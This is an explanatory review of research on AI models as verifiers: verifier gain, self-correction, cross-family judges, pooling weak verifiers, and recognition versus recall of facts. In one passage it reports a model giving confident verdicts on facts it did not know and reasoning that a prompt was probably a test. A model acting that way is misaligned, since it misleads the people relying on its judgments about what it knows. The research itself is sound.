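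A developer can get this improvement by sampling new answers from the generator until the judge accepts one. Lu and colleagues tried this with 144 pairs of models, allowing up to ten attempts per question, and found that verifier gain predicted the actual improvement well.

Verifier gain can still mislead when some questions are much harder than others. Suppose a generator gets 90 of 100 easy questions right and 10 of 100 hard ones, and a judge accepts every answer to an easy question and rejects every answer to a hard one. The generator's accuracy is 50%, but the accepted answers are 90% accurate, a gain of 40 points. This judge can warn a reader which answers to distrust, but it can't pick the better of two answers to the same question, so generating more answers to each question wouldn't help. For this reason, Saunders and colleagues compared only answers to the same question. Song and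 colleagues' gap also avoids the problem because it reweights the answers to each question separately.

### Comparing verdicts with answers

Many studies ask a model open questions, then ask it to judge claims about the same facts, and report the difference between the two scores as the gap. This difference can be positive even if the model is no better at judging than at answering. Suppose a model knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest. If all its guesses on the open questions are wrong, it scores 40%. If the claims are put as yes/no questions and "yes" is correct for half of them, half its guesses are right, so it scores 70%, and the 30-point difference comes entirely from guessing.

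To correct for this, Davidson and colleagues subtract the score from always giving the more common verdict, which is max(α, 1 − α) if a share α of the candidate answers is incorrect:

corrected score = judge's accuracy − max(α, 1 − α)

When 10% of the candidates are incorrect, a judge must be more than 90% accurate to score above zero. In the example, where α is 50%, the corrected score is 20 points. The highest possible corrected score is 50 points, so this isn't directly comparable with the 40% on open questions either. Dividing 20 by 50 gives 40%, which equals the generation score, so there is no longer a gap.

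*VerifierBench* (2026) tests programs that language models write to check the work of AI agents. It uses a normalised score on which a verifier that always gives the same verdict gets zero. Its results also show that an average error rate can mislead. In one batch of tests, about a third of the 222 programs were useless because they rejected everything, right or wrong. These programs produced more than 93% of all false rejections, so the average false rejection rate would wrongly suggest that the programs were too strict in general.

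The choice of wrong candidates also matters. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models whether a song had held a given position on the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart, in a particular week. Some wrong candidates were random songs from that week's top ten, and others had held the same position in a nearby week. The models rejected the songs from nearby weeks significantly less often, especially when the weeks were adjacent.

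The measured gap depends on which wrong answers researchers ask the model to judge. Changing them can change its verification score but not its generation score, because an open question includes no candidate answers. Suppose a model can name the right song for a given week 60% of the time. As a judge, it accepts 90% of correct candidates and rejects 95% of random wrong songs, but only 70% of those from nearby weeks. If half the candidates are correct, its accuracy is 92.5% with random songs and 80% with songs from nearby weeks. Rescaling so that guessing scores 0% and perfect accuracy scores 100% turns these into 85% and 60%. The gap is therefore 25 points with random songs and zero with songs from nearby weeks.

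This may help explain why Song and colleagues found no gap on trivia, while Davidson and colleagues found that models could verify some facts they couldn't produce. In Song's test, the wrong candidates were the model's own answers, which are the mistakes it finds most plausible. Davidson and colleagues supplied the candidates, including correct answers that the model might never have produced. Tests of an AI judge of science should use the kind of mistakes that a capable generator makes, since the judge will face those.

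### Coverage and selection

When a generator produces several answers, coverage is the probability that at least one of them is correct. Selection is the judge's ability to pick a correct one. Suppose a model writes four answers, and the correct ones are those the judge ranks first and third. The four answers form six possible pairs. Five pairs contain at least one correct answer, so coverage for two answers is 83%. In four pairs, the answer the judge ranks higher is correct, so selection succeeds 67% of the time. Picking at random would succeed 50% of the time. *V-STaR* (2024) gives a formula for this counting that works for any number of answers and is more reliable than repeatedly drawing samples and averaging the results.

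In this example, the gap in Song's sense is the rise from 50% to 67%. Saad-Falcon and colleagues use the term for the remaining shortfall, from 67% to 83%. A study that reported only coverage would show what a perfect judge could achieve with these answers, but it would not measure the developers' actual judge.

The difference between coverage and selection grows with the number of samples. If each sample is correct with probability p, independently of the others, coverage after N samples is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which approaches 100% for any p above zero. Suppose p is 10%, and the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of incorrect ones. An accepted answer is then equally likely to be correct or incorrect. With ten samples, coverage is 65%, and submitting an accepted answer succeeds 43% of the time. With fifty, coverage is over 99%, but the success rate can't rise above 50%. *Sample, Mix,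 or Verify?* (2026) proves a general version of this result, in which false acceptances lower the success rate only slightly when there are few samples, but limit how high it can rise when there are many.

The ceiling is lower when correct answers are rarer. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) models this with easy and hard tasks that differ in the generator's chance of success but not in the verifier's error rates. A formula in *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) can be applied to a judge that accepts every correct answer and 2% of incorrect ones. If half of the generator's answers are correct, about 2% of the accepted answers are wrong. If only 1% are correct, 66% of the accepted answers are wrong. In the same study, human experts re-marked mathematical solutions that a verifier had accepted. The share of wrong solutions rose with the number of attempts the generator had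 needed before one passed, and language models that re-marked the same solutions underestimated that share. A generator of new scientific hypotheses is probably wrong most of the time, so its judge would need a very low false acceptance rate.

### Flaws that a model detects but cannot state

In 2022, before the current definitions existed, Saunders and colleagues measured three abilities on one scale. They trained the same models to write answers, to judge whether an answer had a flaw (discrimination), and to describe the flaw (critique). Comparing the first two abilities gives the generator–discriminator gap, which is how much the answers improve when a model picks the better of two it wrote. For the critique score, the model criticised both answers, people rated how serious each criticism was, and the answer with the less serious criticism was selected. On some artificial tasks, such as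 addition, a program rated the criticisms instead.

For summaries of short texts, the models chose better answers by discrimination than by critique, and the difference stayed about the same as the models got larger. Discrimination also did better on a logic puzzle in which the model must find values that make a formula true. Saunders and colleagues took this as a sign that models detect flaws they don't put into words. They acknowledged that, for the summaries, a discriminator might instead recognise a careless author's writing style without finding any flaw. If a judge of science worked that way, its verdicts could be right more often than chance, but it couldn't give scientists reasons to check.

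Critique did better than discrimination on six-digit addition and on a set of reading-comprehension questions. This may be partly because the program confirmed or dismissed the flaws a model suggested, including uncertain ones, while the discriminator had no outside help.

The summaries had no answer key, so human ratings served as the ground truth. In a separate experiment, people who read the model's summaries unaided found flaws in 54% of them, while other people who could also see criticisms written by a model found flaws in 78%. Some of the additional flaws were minor, but the raters had evidently missed real ones too. If the gap is measured against their ratings, a judge that overlooks the same flaws as the raters will look better than it is.

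## Can a model check its own answers, and does a different model do better?

A developer's cheapest option is to have the generator judge its own answers. If recognising errors is easier than avoiding them, a model should be able to improve its answers by rereading them. Early papers on self-correction reported promising results, but many of the gains depended on help that the model would not have in practice. Researchers have since compared self-verification with judging by other models, and have tried stronger judges, combinations of judges, and training.

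### Early attempts at self-correction

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had four models answer a question, review the answer for problems, and answer again in the light of the review. The models had no tools or outside feedback. Two of the tests were GSM8K, the set of school-level mathematics problems, and CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The table gives the accuracy before and after each round of review:

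| Model | Test | First answer | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | CommonSenseQA | 84.0% | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |
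| Llama 2 70B | CommonSenseQA | 64.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% |

Every model did worse after two rounds than before. All except GPT-3.5 answered only 200 questions from each set, so chance could explain a drop of one or two points, but not the largest drops.

To see why revision can do harm, let a be the accuracy of the first answers, b the share of correct answers that the model spoils, and c the share of wrong answers that it repairs. Then:

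accuracy after revision = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)c

Revision raises accuracy only if (1 − a)c > ab, where a is the model's initial accuracy, b is the fraction of its correct answers that it makes wrong, and c is the fraction of its wrong answers that it corrects. GPT-4 initially got 95.5% of the GSM8K problems right, so c would have had to be more than 21 times b for revision to help. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer on about three quarters of the same problems, and when it changed an answer, it more often made a correct one wrong than corrected a wrong one.

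The wording of the review request also mattered. Across three wordings, Llama 2's accuracy on GSM8K after one round of review ranged from 43.5% to 58.0%. If the model revised only real mistakes, the wording would not matter so much. Huang and colleagues suggest that the request acts as an extra prompt, which can lead the model away from an answer that was already the best it could give.

Earlier studies had reported gains of about 7 points on GSM8K and 15 on CommonSenseQA, but they used the answer key to decide when to stop, so the model never revised a correct answer. This sets b to zero in the formula, so accuracy rises if the model corrects any of its wrong answers. Even a model that guessed at random would eventually get a multiple-choice question right if it kept guessing until its answer matched the key. When Huang and colleagues used the key in the same way, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA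 rose from 75.8% to 89.7%, whereas it had nearly halved without the key.

Poor instructions for the first answer could also make self-correction appear to help. One study had models write a sentence containing a given set of words and reported that self-correction raised the score from 44% to 67%. Its review instructions described the task more fully than its instructions for the first attempt. When Huang and colleagues put the full description at the start, the first attempt scored 81.8%, and revision lowered the score to 75.1%.

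They also tested a debate among three copies of one model on GSM8K. With nine responses in total, the debate reached 83.0% accuracy, which was better than a single answer, but taking the most common of nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed research up to May 2024 and reached a similar conclusion. They found no major study in which prompting alone enabled a model to correct itself on general tasks under fair conditions. They consider a test fair if it starts from the best first answer the model can give with the information available to the reviser. The revisions in *Constitutional AI* did not meet this standard because the first prompt had not asked for a harmless answer, and neither did systems that searched the web only when revising. Similarly, if an AI judge of science can look up papers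 and the generator cannot, an improvement may show only that looking up papers helps.

The survey concluded that the main difficulty is producing feedback, because models could usually revise an answer well if they received reliable criticism but could not reliably criticise their own answers. The exceptions were tasks whose answers divide into parts that are much easier to check. For example, a model asked to name several politicians born in New York has to produce the whole list at once, but it can then check each name separately.

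### When a self-check rejects correct answers

Self-correction can fail even on puzzles that a short program can check. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) gave GPT-4 a hundred examples of each of four tasks. In the Game of 24, it had to combine four numbers to make 24, and in graph colouring, it had to colour the points of a network so that linked points had different colours. Blocksworld required a plan for stacking blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld was the same task with the familiar names disguised.

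GPT-4 proposed a solution, judged it, and tried again if it found a fault, for up to 15 rounds. The researchers also replaced GPT-4's verdicts with those of a program that was always right, first telling GPT-4 each time that its answer was wrong, and then simply asking the original question again:

| Task | Single answer | GPT-4 judges | Program judges, GPT-4 told when wrong | Program judges, 15 fresh attempts |
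|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 9% |

In graph colouring, the main problem was that GPT-4 rejected valid answers. Of 500 proposed colourings, it accepted only 5 of the 118 valid ones and 25 of the 382 invalid ones. Its verdicts were right 72.4% of the time, but it would have scored 76.4% by rejecting everything. Only 17% of the colourings it accepted were valid, compared with 24% of the whole set, so the verifier gain was about −7 points. In the loop, GPT-4 discarded most of its valid solutions and often ended with an invalid one.

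A program checks a colouring by comparing the colours at the two ends of each link. When GPT-4, now an old model, criticised colourings, it often mentioned links that did not exist. In the Game of 24, it sometimes calculated correctly that an expression equalled 24 and still marked it wrong. It was fairly good at checking Blocksworld plans, accepting 131 of 155 valid plans and only 64 of 345 invalid ones, and self-correction helped on that task.

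On three of the tasks, asking GPT-4 the same question repeatedly until the program accepted an answer worked about as well as telling it what was wrong. The exception was again Blocksworld, where GPT-4's success rate was 87% when it was told the first faulty step and 60% when it was told only that its plan was wrong. Stechly and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to having many guesses and a reliable verifier.

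### Does a model overlook errors because they are its own?

A model might know enough to recognise an error but fail to use that knowledge on its own text. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by putting the same mistake in two places. In one condition, the user's message contained the mistake. In the other, it formed the start of the model's reply, and the model could continue from there. Tsui then compared how often the model reached the correct answer:

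blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after a mistake in its own reply) / (accuracy after the same mistake in the user's message)

Models recovered from mistakes in their own replies less often than from the same mistakes in the user's messages. This relative drop, called the blind spot, averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in long reasoning and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model. For example, a model that recovered from 80% of the mistakes in the user's messages but only 28% of those in its own replies would have a blind spot of 65%. Since the mistakes were identical in both places, a lack of knowledge could not explain the difference.

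Tsui traces the blind spot to training examples in which writers rarely correct themselves. The typical example in five common training sets contained none of the words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait" and "however". Adding "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average.

However, Tsui had planted these mistakes in the models' replies. In a further test, Tsui collected mistakes that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, then presented them as someone else's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Apparent authorship therefore explains only a small part of the errors that models leave uncorrected. They may miss the rest because they don't know enough to recognize them.

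This limits what a developer can gain by having the model review its text in a new conversation. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes the method partly because the text would then look like someone else's, but does not measure the blind spot directly. A fresh copy of the model may criticise the text more readily, but it has no more knowledge than the copy that wrote it.

### Judges from the same family and from other families

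A judge from another model family may have different knowledge. Lu and colleagues compared models checking their own answers, answers from another model in the same family, and answers from other families. They treated base models and models with further training as separate families, even when both came from the same developer. Verifier gains were smallest when models checked their own answers, larger when they checked another model in the same family, and largest across families.

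False acceptances explain much of this. Among the 21 models with further training, those that solved more problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or models in the same family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. Larger models judged answers more accurately overall and rejected fewer correct ones, but false acceptance rates did not fall consistently with size.

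Similarity between models' solutions reduced the gains even when the models came from different families. Lu and colleagues measured this similarity by converting each solution by 12 of the models into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Across 108 cross-family pairings, judges accepted wrong answers more often when their own solutions resembled the generator's.

Lu and colleagues conclude that models are biased towards solutions that resemble their own reasoning. Self-preference usually means a judge's tendency to favour its own work over equally good work by others. But a judge can accept its own mistakes without this preference. Zhou and colleagues observed that judges tend to solve a problem themselves and compare their result with the given answer, so a judge that makes the same mistake approves the answer, whoever wrote it. Rewriting an answer in another style might reduce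 a preference for familiar prose, but it would not help a judge that repeats the error.

The settings also differ in generator strength. A strong model judging itself checks answers from a strong generator, while its cross-family average includes weaker generators. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, whichever model wrote them. Its verifier gain is about 5 points if the generator is right 90% of the time, and about 19 points if the generator is right half the time. Part of the cross-family advantage may therefore come from weaker generators, and the link with similarity may have the same cause if strong models tend to write similar solutions.

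Gains also varied with the kind of question, and were larger on school and competition mathematics, sudoku, and 3SAT (finding values that make a logical formula true). They were smaller on everyday knowledge, general questions about the natural and social sciences, and GPQA, the tests closest to judging scientific accuracy. Lu and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to the knowledge that checking requires, as Song and colleagues did for trivia.

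Matrix multiplication was also among the tasks with smaller gains. Lu and colleagues say there is no shortcut for checking a matrix product, but Freivalds' random test is one. The small gains suggest that the models did not use this test or could not carry it out reliably.

### Why a second check adds little

Self-verification, in which a model judges its own finished answers, helped least with two newer model families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, which often check their work while solving a problem. Lu and colleagues searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "that's wrong", and found such phrases in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek-R1's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families.

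Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 problems right at first, then finds and fixes 30 of its 40 mistakes before it answers. A second check that relies on the same knowledge and methods will probably miss most of the remaining ten mistakes, because the first check missed them too. If it still had a 75% chance of catching each one, it would find seven or eight. Even a perfect second check could add only ten points to the model's accuracy.

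A comparison of Qwen models before and after reasoning training, which rewards models for solving problems, fits this explanation. The training made Qwen3 models much better at solving problems but also more likely to accept their own wrong answers, and it reduced their gains from self-verification. The same models became better at judging answers from other model families.

Lu and colleagues present the explanation as a hypothesis. A phrase such as "let me check" doesn't prove that a real check followed, and the families differ in many other ways. If the hypothesis is right, a small gain from self-verification may mean that the model has already checked its work, rather than that it is unable to.

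### Choosing among eight answers

A model can write a correct answer and still fail to pick it. In 2026, Jain's *The Self-Verification Cliff* tested GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash on 86 problems from AIME, a competition for school students with whole-number answers. GPT-5.4-mini wrote eight answers to each problem. At least one was correct on 47 problems (54.7%), but the model picked a correct one on only 36 (41.9%).

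Jain calculates that GPT-5.4-mini, choosing among its own answers, recovered 36% of the improvement possible with perfect choices. This implies that a single answer was right about 35% of the time and that choosing raised accuracy by about seven percentage points. Song and colleagues' generation–verification gap was therefore positive, even though the model passed over a correct answer on 11 problems. Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered 43% of the possible improvement.

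According to Jain, the shortfall widens as models get better at generating answers, but this is based on only two models. Compared with self-selection, a stronger judge from the other family raised the score by 3.5 points and a weaker one lowered it by 2.3. On 86 problems, those are differences of three problems and two problems, which could easily be chance. Neither model is its developer's strongest today, and the problems came from a single mathematics competition. The study shows that self-selection can leave many correct answers unused, but not how the shortfall changes with capability or how large it would be in science.

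### Stronger judges

Zhou and colleagues compared each model's ability to solve problems with its balanced accuracy as a judge, which is the average of the share of correct answers it accepts and the share of wrong answers it rejects. Guessing scores 50%. On problems of medium difficulty, judging improved almost in step with solving, which suggests that a stronger judge is worth having for those problems.

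On problems that models solved only 10% to 30% of the time, using a more capable judge helped much less. Balanced accuracy in mathematics levelled off at about 65%. On knowledge questions and verbal reasoning, more capable judges did no better, and on verbal reasoning, which included GPQA Diamond, judges did worse than guessing. A stronger model may therefore help least on the questions for which a scientist most needs a better judge.

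One reason is that the judges tend to solve the problem themselves. On the hard set, 39.1% of wrongful rejections involved a mistake in the judge's own solution. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick et al., 2025), which Zhou and colleagues cite, found that a judge's performance changes significantly with its ability to answer the question. This weakens the case for using a judge on questions it could not have answered itself.

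A verifier can catch a much smaller share of errors when the generator is stronger. Qwen2.5 72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions written by Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3 32B. Weak generators often contradict themselves or make other mistakes that are easy to spot. Strong ones may miss a case early and then reason consistently from that mistake, which makes the solution look sound.

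With strong generators, GPT-4o was little better as a judge than the far smaller Qwen2.5 7B, and neither raised accuracy by more than about ten points. Strong judges helped most with weaker generators. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, using GPT-4o as the judge cut Gemma 2 27B's lead over Gemma 2 9B from 10.3 points to 2.5. Pairing a weaker generator with a strong judge could save a developer money, but a strong judge doesn't help much with checking the best available generator.

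### Combining weak judges

Weaver, which pools many weak verifiers, used 33 open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Some were language models prompted as judges, and others were reward models, which are trained to score answers. According to Saad-Falcon and colleagues, the individual verifiers were right between 43% and 62% of the time on GPQA Diamond. Their collective decision was right 91% of the time when at least 20 agreed, but only 48% of the time when they were evenly split.

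The difficulty is deciding how far to trust each verifier without an answer key. Weaver uses correct answers for only about 1% of the test data. It converts every score into a yes or no and discards verifiers whose verdicts are too lopsided, such as those that accept nearly everything on a hard test. It then estimates the accuracy of the rest from how often they agree. Let p be the share of answers that are correct, and suppose verifier 1 accepts a share t₁ of correct answers and f₁ of incorrect ones, and verifier 2 accepts t₂ and f₂. If their errors are independent, the share of all answers that both accept is:

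pt₁t₂ + (1 − p)f₁f₂

The 1% sample gives an estimate of p, and Weaver can measure the share of answers that both verifiers accept without knowing which answers are correct. It does this for every pair of verifiers and finds the values of t and f that best fit all the shares. It then uses those values to calculate the probability that each answer is correct, and selects the most probable answer.

For example, suppose half the answers are correct and two judges each accept 80% of the correct ones and 20% of the incorrect ones. Both will accept the same answer 34% of the time. If each judge instead accepted half the answers at random, that would happen only 25% of the time. Weaver treats the extra agreement as a sign that the judges are detecting correct answers.

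The developers tested several ways of choosing from 100 answers by Llama 3.3 70B. MMLU Pro is a set of college-level questions in many subjects, and MATH500 is a set of mathematics problems:

| Method | GPQA Diamond | MMLU Pro | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 42.9% | 69.9% | 78.0% |
| Self-verification | 43.1% | 69.5% | 78.1% |
| Most common answer | 47.4% | 74.4% | 83.0% |
| Plain average of ten reward models | 41.3% | 71.4% | 75.4% |
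| Weaver | 72.1% | 90.2% | 93.4% |
| Perfect choice | 81.0% | 92.0% | 98.6% |

These figures come from *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, though the developers' website gives slightly different ones for GPQA Diamond. Weaver recovered most of the possible improvement with either set of figures. Self-verification did practically no better than taking the first answer on any of the three tests. A plain average of ten highly ranked reward models did worse than taking the first answer on two of them, so using many verifiers was not enough without suitable weights.

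### When judges make the same mistakes

Weaver's calculation can go wrong if verifiers share errors. Suppose two judges know nothing about a subject but accept the same arbitrary half of the answers because they learned the same superficial habit. If half the answers are correct, two perfect judges would also accept the same half as each other, so agreement alone doesn't show whether judges know the subject.

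When two judges share some of their errors, their combined verdict looks more certain than it should. For example, two judges might each accept 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, with half of all answers being correct. If the judges err independently, an answer that both accept has a 94% chance of being correct. If the second judge always repeats the first one's verdict, the chance is only 80%.

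Real models fall in between, as shown by the overlapping errors of GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on stock prices. The Weaver paper also reports diminishing gains from adding verifiers, which it attributes partly to shared biases on hard examples. Combining up to 15 verifiers improved on the best single one by at most 8.5%. Weaver's verifiers made different enough errors to be useful together on GPQA Diamond, but that may not hold for a new scientific question, where all the judges may have learned the same mistaken view from the same literature. They could then all agree on a wrong answer, as the physicists who believed in the luminiferous aether did.

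The test was also easier than judging an open scientific claim, because GPQA Diamond is multiple choice. Weaver had more trouble with a set of hard competition problems, for which few of the generated answers were correct. Its developers tried to improve its estimates by grouping questions by their observed ratio of correct to incorrect answers, but that ratio can't be calculated for new questions without an answer key.

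### Training models to correct themselves

Developers can also train a model to criticise and revise its own work. Kamoi and colleagues found that this worked on many tasks when there were enough examples of good feedback. Many of the methods they reviewed used more than 100,000 examples, often written by a stronger model. The developer of the strongest model has no stronger model to write them, and paying people to do it would be expensive. Some studies also trained the reviser more thoroughly than the generator, so part of the improvement might have come from the extra training rather than from checking.

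Tsui used far fewer examples and reduced the blind spot by 76%, training on 5,306 examples in which a mistake was followed by its correction. This shows that a small amount of training can make a model use knowledge it already has. Such training would do less for the natural mistakes in Tsui's other test, since the models missed about nine in ten of those even when the mistakes appeared to be someone else's.

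Training in long reasoning may work partly in the same way. Tsui examined two datasets written by reasoning models and found that the median example contained 30 words that could signal a correction in one dataset and 170 in the other. A model trained on such text learns to check its work while it answers. Together with Lu and colleagues' findings, this suggests that the training can make a model much better at generating answers without making it able to find the mistakes left in its final answers.

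Reinforcement learning needs no written feedback, but Kamoi and colleagues recommend it for tasks whose answers are easy to evaluate. If a developer knows the right answer to a mathematics problem, they can reward a model for correcting a wrong answer. For a disputed scientific claim, someone would first have to establish whether the correction was right.

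## Can models recognise scientific facts that they cannot recall?

An AI judge with no papers or search tools has to decide from memory whether a claim is true. If the claim is a plain fact, the judge's only possible advantage over the generator is recognising something the generator could not recall. Models can do this, but mainly for facts that appeared in their training data often enough to be recognised but too rarely to be recalled.

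### Learning and forgetting invented facts

Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, 25 in each of six categories that included science and medicine, with ten sentences stating each fact. They used these sentences to train two open models from each of four families (Gemma 3, Llama 3.2, Phi-4 and Qwen 3), one with 3 to 4 billion parameters and one with 11 to 14 billion. The training text contained no questions. After every pass through the sentences, the researchers tested recall with questions such as what cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, and recognition with questions such as whether Hoibalbali cures it. They also included false pairings that the models should reject.

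Every model learned to recognise the facts before it could recall them, and for a time recognised them well above chance while recalling almost none. With more training, both abilities levelled off and the gap closed, except in the smallest Phi-4 model, where a gap remained throughout. Recognition came before recall in nearly every category. Developers usually follow training by watching the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the training text, but the loss did not show when the gap opened or closed.

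In the second phase, the researchers trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. Recall of the invented facts collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly and then stabilised. It stayed higher in larger models and in those trained longer on the invented facts. A gap between recognition and recall can therefore come from forgetting as well as from incomplete learning.

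The false pairings may account for some of recognition's advantage over recall. The ones the paper describes pair an invented cure with a real disease, as in the question of whether Hoibalbali cures malaria. The researchers chose real diseases because such questions have a clear answer, but a model can reject this pairing using what it has already learned about malaria. Distinguishing Hoibalbali from another invented cure for the same disease would be harder, and closer to what a judge of science has to do.

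### Three levels of exposure

Davidson and colleagues could not control what commercial models were trained on, so they used events from 2002 to 2024 that had received different amounts of coverage: closing values of the S&P 500 share index, NBA basketball scores, and winning Mega Millions lottery numbers. Each model had to recall the true figure, accept it when asked about it, and reject an altered one. The altered versions changed index values by up to 2% and scores by up to ten points, and changed two of the five lottery numbers.

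The results fell into three regimes:

- With too little exposure, a model can neither recall nor recognise the fact.
- With more exposure, it can recognise the fact but often can't recall it.
- With ample exposure, it can do both, and the gap closes.

Recent events tended to be further through the regimes than older ones. For subjects with better coverage, models could both recognise and recall facts starting from an earlier year. The lottery numbers did not fully reach the third regime in any year.

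If the same is true of scientific facts, a judge working from memory is little help in checking a textbook constant, because the generator can recall it too. It is no help with a result from one obscure paper or anything published after it was trained. It can help with facts between these extremes, but users can't easily tell which facts those are.

A judge may also give no sign that it doesn't know a fact. Some models declined to recall poorly covered events, but none declined to give a verdict. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged statements about a lottery draw from more than twenty years earlier without any memory of the draw. In one case it reasoned that exact statements in such prompts often match the record, and in another that the numbers were probably made up to test it.

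### A disputed basketball score

Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the score of an NBA game from 2013, and Alice is right. For games of that period, GPT 5.4 recalls the score 50% of the time, accepts 80% of true scores and rejects 88% of false ones. Asking it for the score is therefore no better than tossing a coin. Davidson and colleagues calculate what happens if it judges each proposed score separately:

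| Outcome | Alice's score | Bob's score | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice wins | Accepted | Rejected | 0.80 × 0.88 | 70.4% |
| Bob wins | Rejected | Accepted | 0.20 × 0.12 | 2.4% |
| Both accepted | Accepted | Accepted | 0.80 × 0.12 | 9.6% |
| Neither accepted | Rejected | Rejected | 0.20 × 0.88 | 17.6% |

Multiplying the rates assumes that the two verdicts are independent, which the paper does not state. They probably aren't, since a model that remembers a game well should judge both scores correctly. Without the assumption, Alice could win anywhere from 68% to 80% of the time, and Bob from 0% to 12%. Alice's lead over Bob is always 68 percentage points, because it equals the true acceptance rate of 80% minus the false acceptance rate of 12%.

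When the model judges each score independently and accepts exactly one, it is right about 97% of the time. It leaves 27% of the disputes unsettled, but this is still useful because Alice and Bob then know to look the game up. The weakness of this test is that Bob's score is a random alteration of the true one. A real Bob might remember the score of another game between the same teams, and the model might remember it too.

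### When a fact changes

In the third phase, the researchers rewrote every training sentence to give a new answer and trained the models further. The models switched to the new answer but still accepted the old one. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state.

They attribute this to the lack of any text saying that the old answer was wrong. Recall doesn't need such text, because if the new cure becomes more probable as the answer to "What cures this disease?", the other answers must become less probable. But "Does the old drug cure it?" and "Does the new drug cure it?" are separate questions, and both answers can be yes, since diseases often have two cures. A model can learn to answer yes to the second without changing its answer to the first.

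Commercial models showed a weaker form of this with the Billboard song chart, where they had more trouble rejecting songs that had held the same position in a nearby week. GPT 5.4 had more trouble with songs from earlier weeks than from later ones, while Gemini 3 Flash had about as much trouble with both. The chart is only a loose parallel, since it remains true that a song was number one last week even after a new song replaces it.

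Scientists often revise their findings, so a judge working from memory might accept both a superseded value and its replacement. This is an inference, because the study used single-step facts, whereas revising a scientific conclusion often means reweighing many results. Some revisions come with an explicit correction. For example, accounts of how biologists counted 46 human chromosomes in 1956 usually mention that textbooks had said 48. The risk is probably greatest when a new figure replaces an old one without such a correction, as with a refined measurement or a changed dose in a treatment guideline. A generator asked for the figure might give the current one, while the judge would also accept a paper that used the old one.

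### Smaller models and more reasoning

Davidson and colleagues also compared three sizes of commercial model from each of two developers. The three middle columns below are averages over the share values, basketball scores and lottery numbers, with the models set to low reasoning effort. The last column is the true acceptance rate minus the false acceptance rate:

| Model | Recalls | Accepts true | Accepts false | Difference |
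|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 82% | 36% | 46 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 71% | 46% | 25 |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0% | 49% | 71% | −22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 17% | 65 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 25% | 64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 44% | 34 |

The researchers report that the gap widens as models get smaller, from 28 to 39 points in the GPT family and from 18 to 31 in the Gemini family. They calculate the gap by subtracting recall from the average accuracy of the verdicts, without correcting for the 50% accuracy that guessing would give. The last column corrects for guessing, so a model that guesses scores 0 and a perfect judge scores 100. This corrected score is within five points of recall for every model except GPT 5.4 nano, which did worse than guessing. By this measure, the smaller models are worse than the larger ones at recognising facts as well as recalling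 them.

The corrected gap remains for some facts. For the 2013 basketball games, GPT 5.4 scores 68 for recognition and 50 for recall. This difference is hard to see in the averages because they combine such games with lottery numbers that the models hardly know and recent share values that they know well.

A smaller model from the same family also adds little new knowledge. At most about 7% of what the smaller models recalled was missing from what the largest model in their family recalled. A model from another developer can add more. When only one of GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash judged a true statement correctly, GPT 5.4 was the correct one in 32% of cases, even though Gemini 3 Flash was the better judge overall.

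Raising the reasoning effort from low to medium left recall almost unchanged in every model, but it made the GPT models more likely to accept both true and false statements. GPT 5.4 mini's acceptance rate rose from 71% to 91% for true statements and from 46% to 57% for false ones, and its average accuracy rose from 63% to 67%. But if 30% of the claims it judged were true, about 40% of those it accepted would be true at either setting. The two larger Gemini models changed little, and the smallest accepted fewer true statements and fewer false ones.

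Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found a much larger benefit from reasoning. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply the answer when shown the original passage up to the point where the answer appeared. By this test, the strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Without reasoning, these models failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts when asked in other ways. In models trained to reason, turning reasoning on recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that they could not recall directly, but at most 20% of the facts they had not stored.

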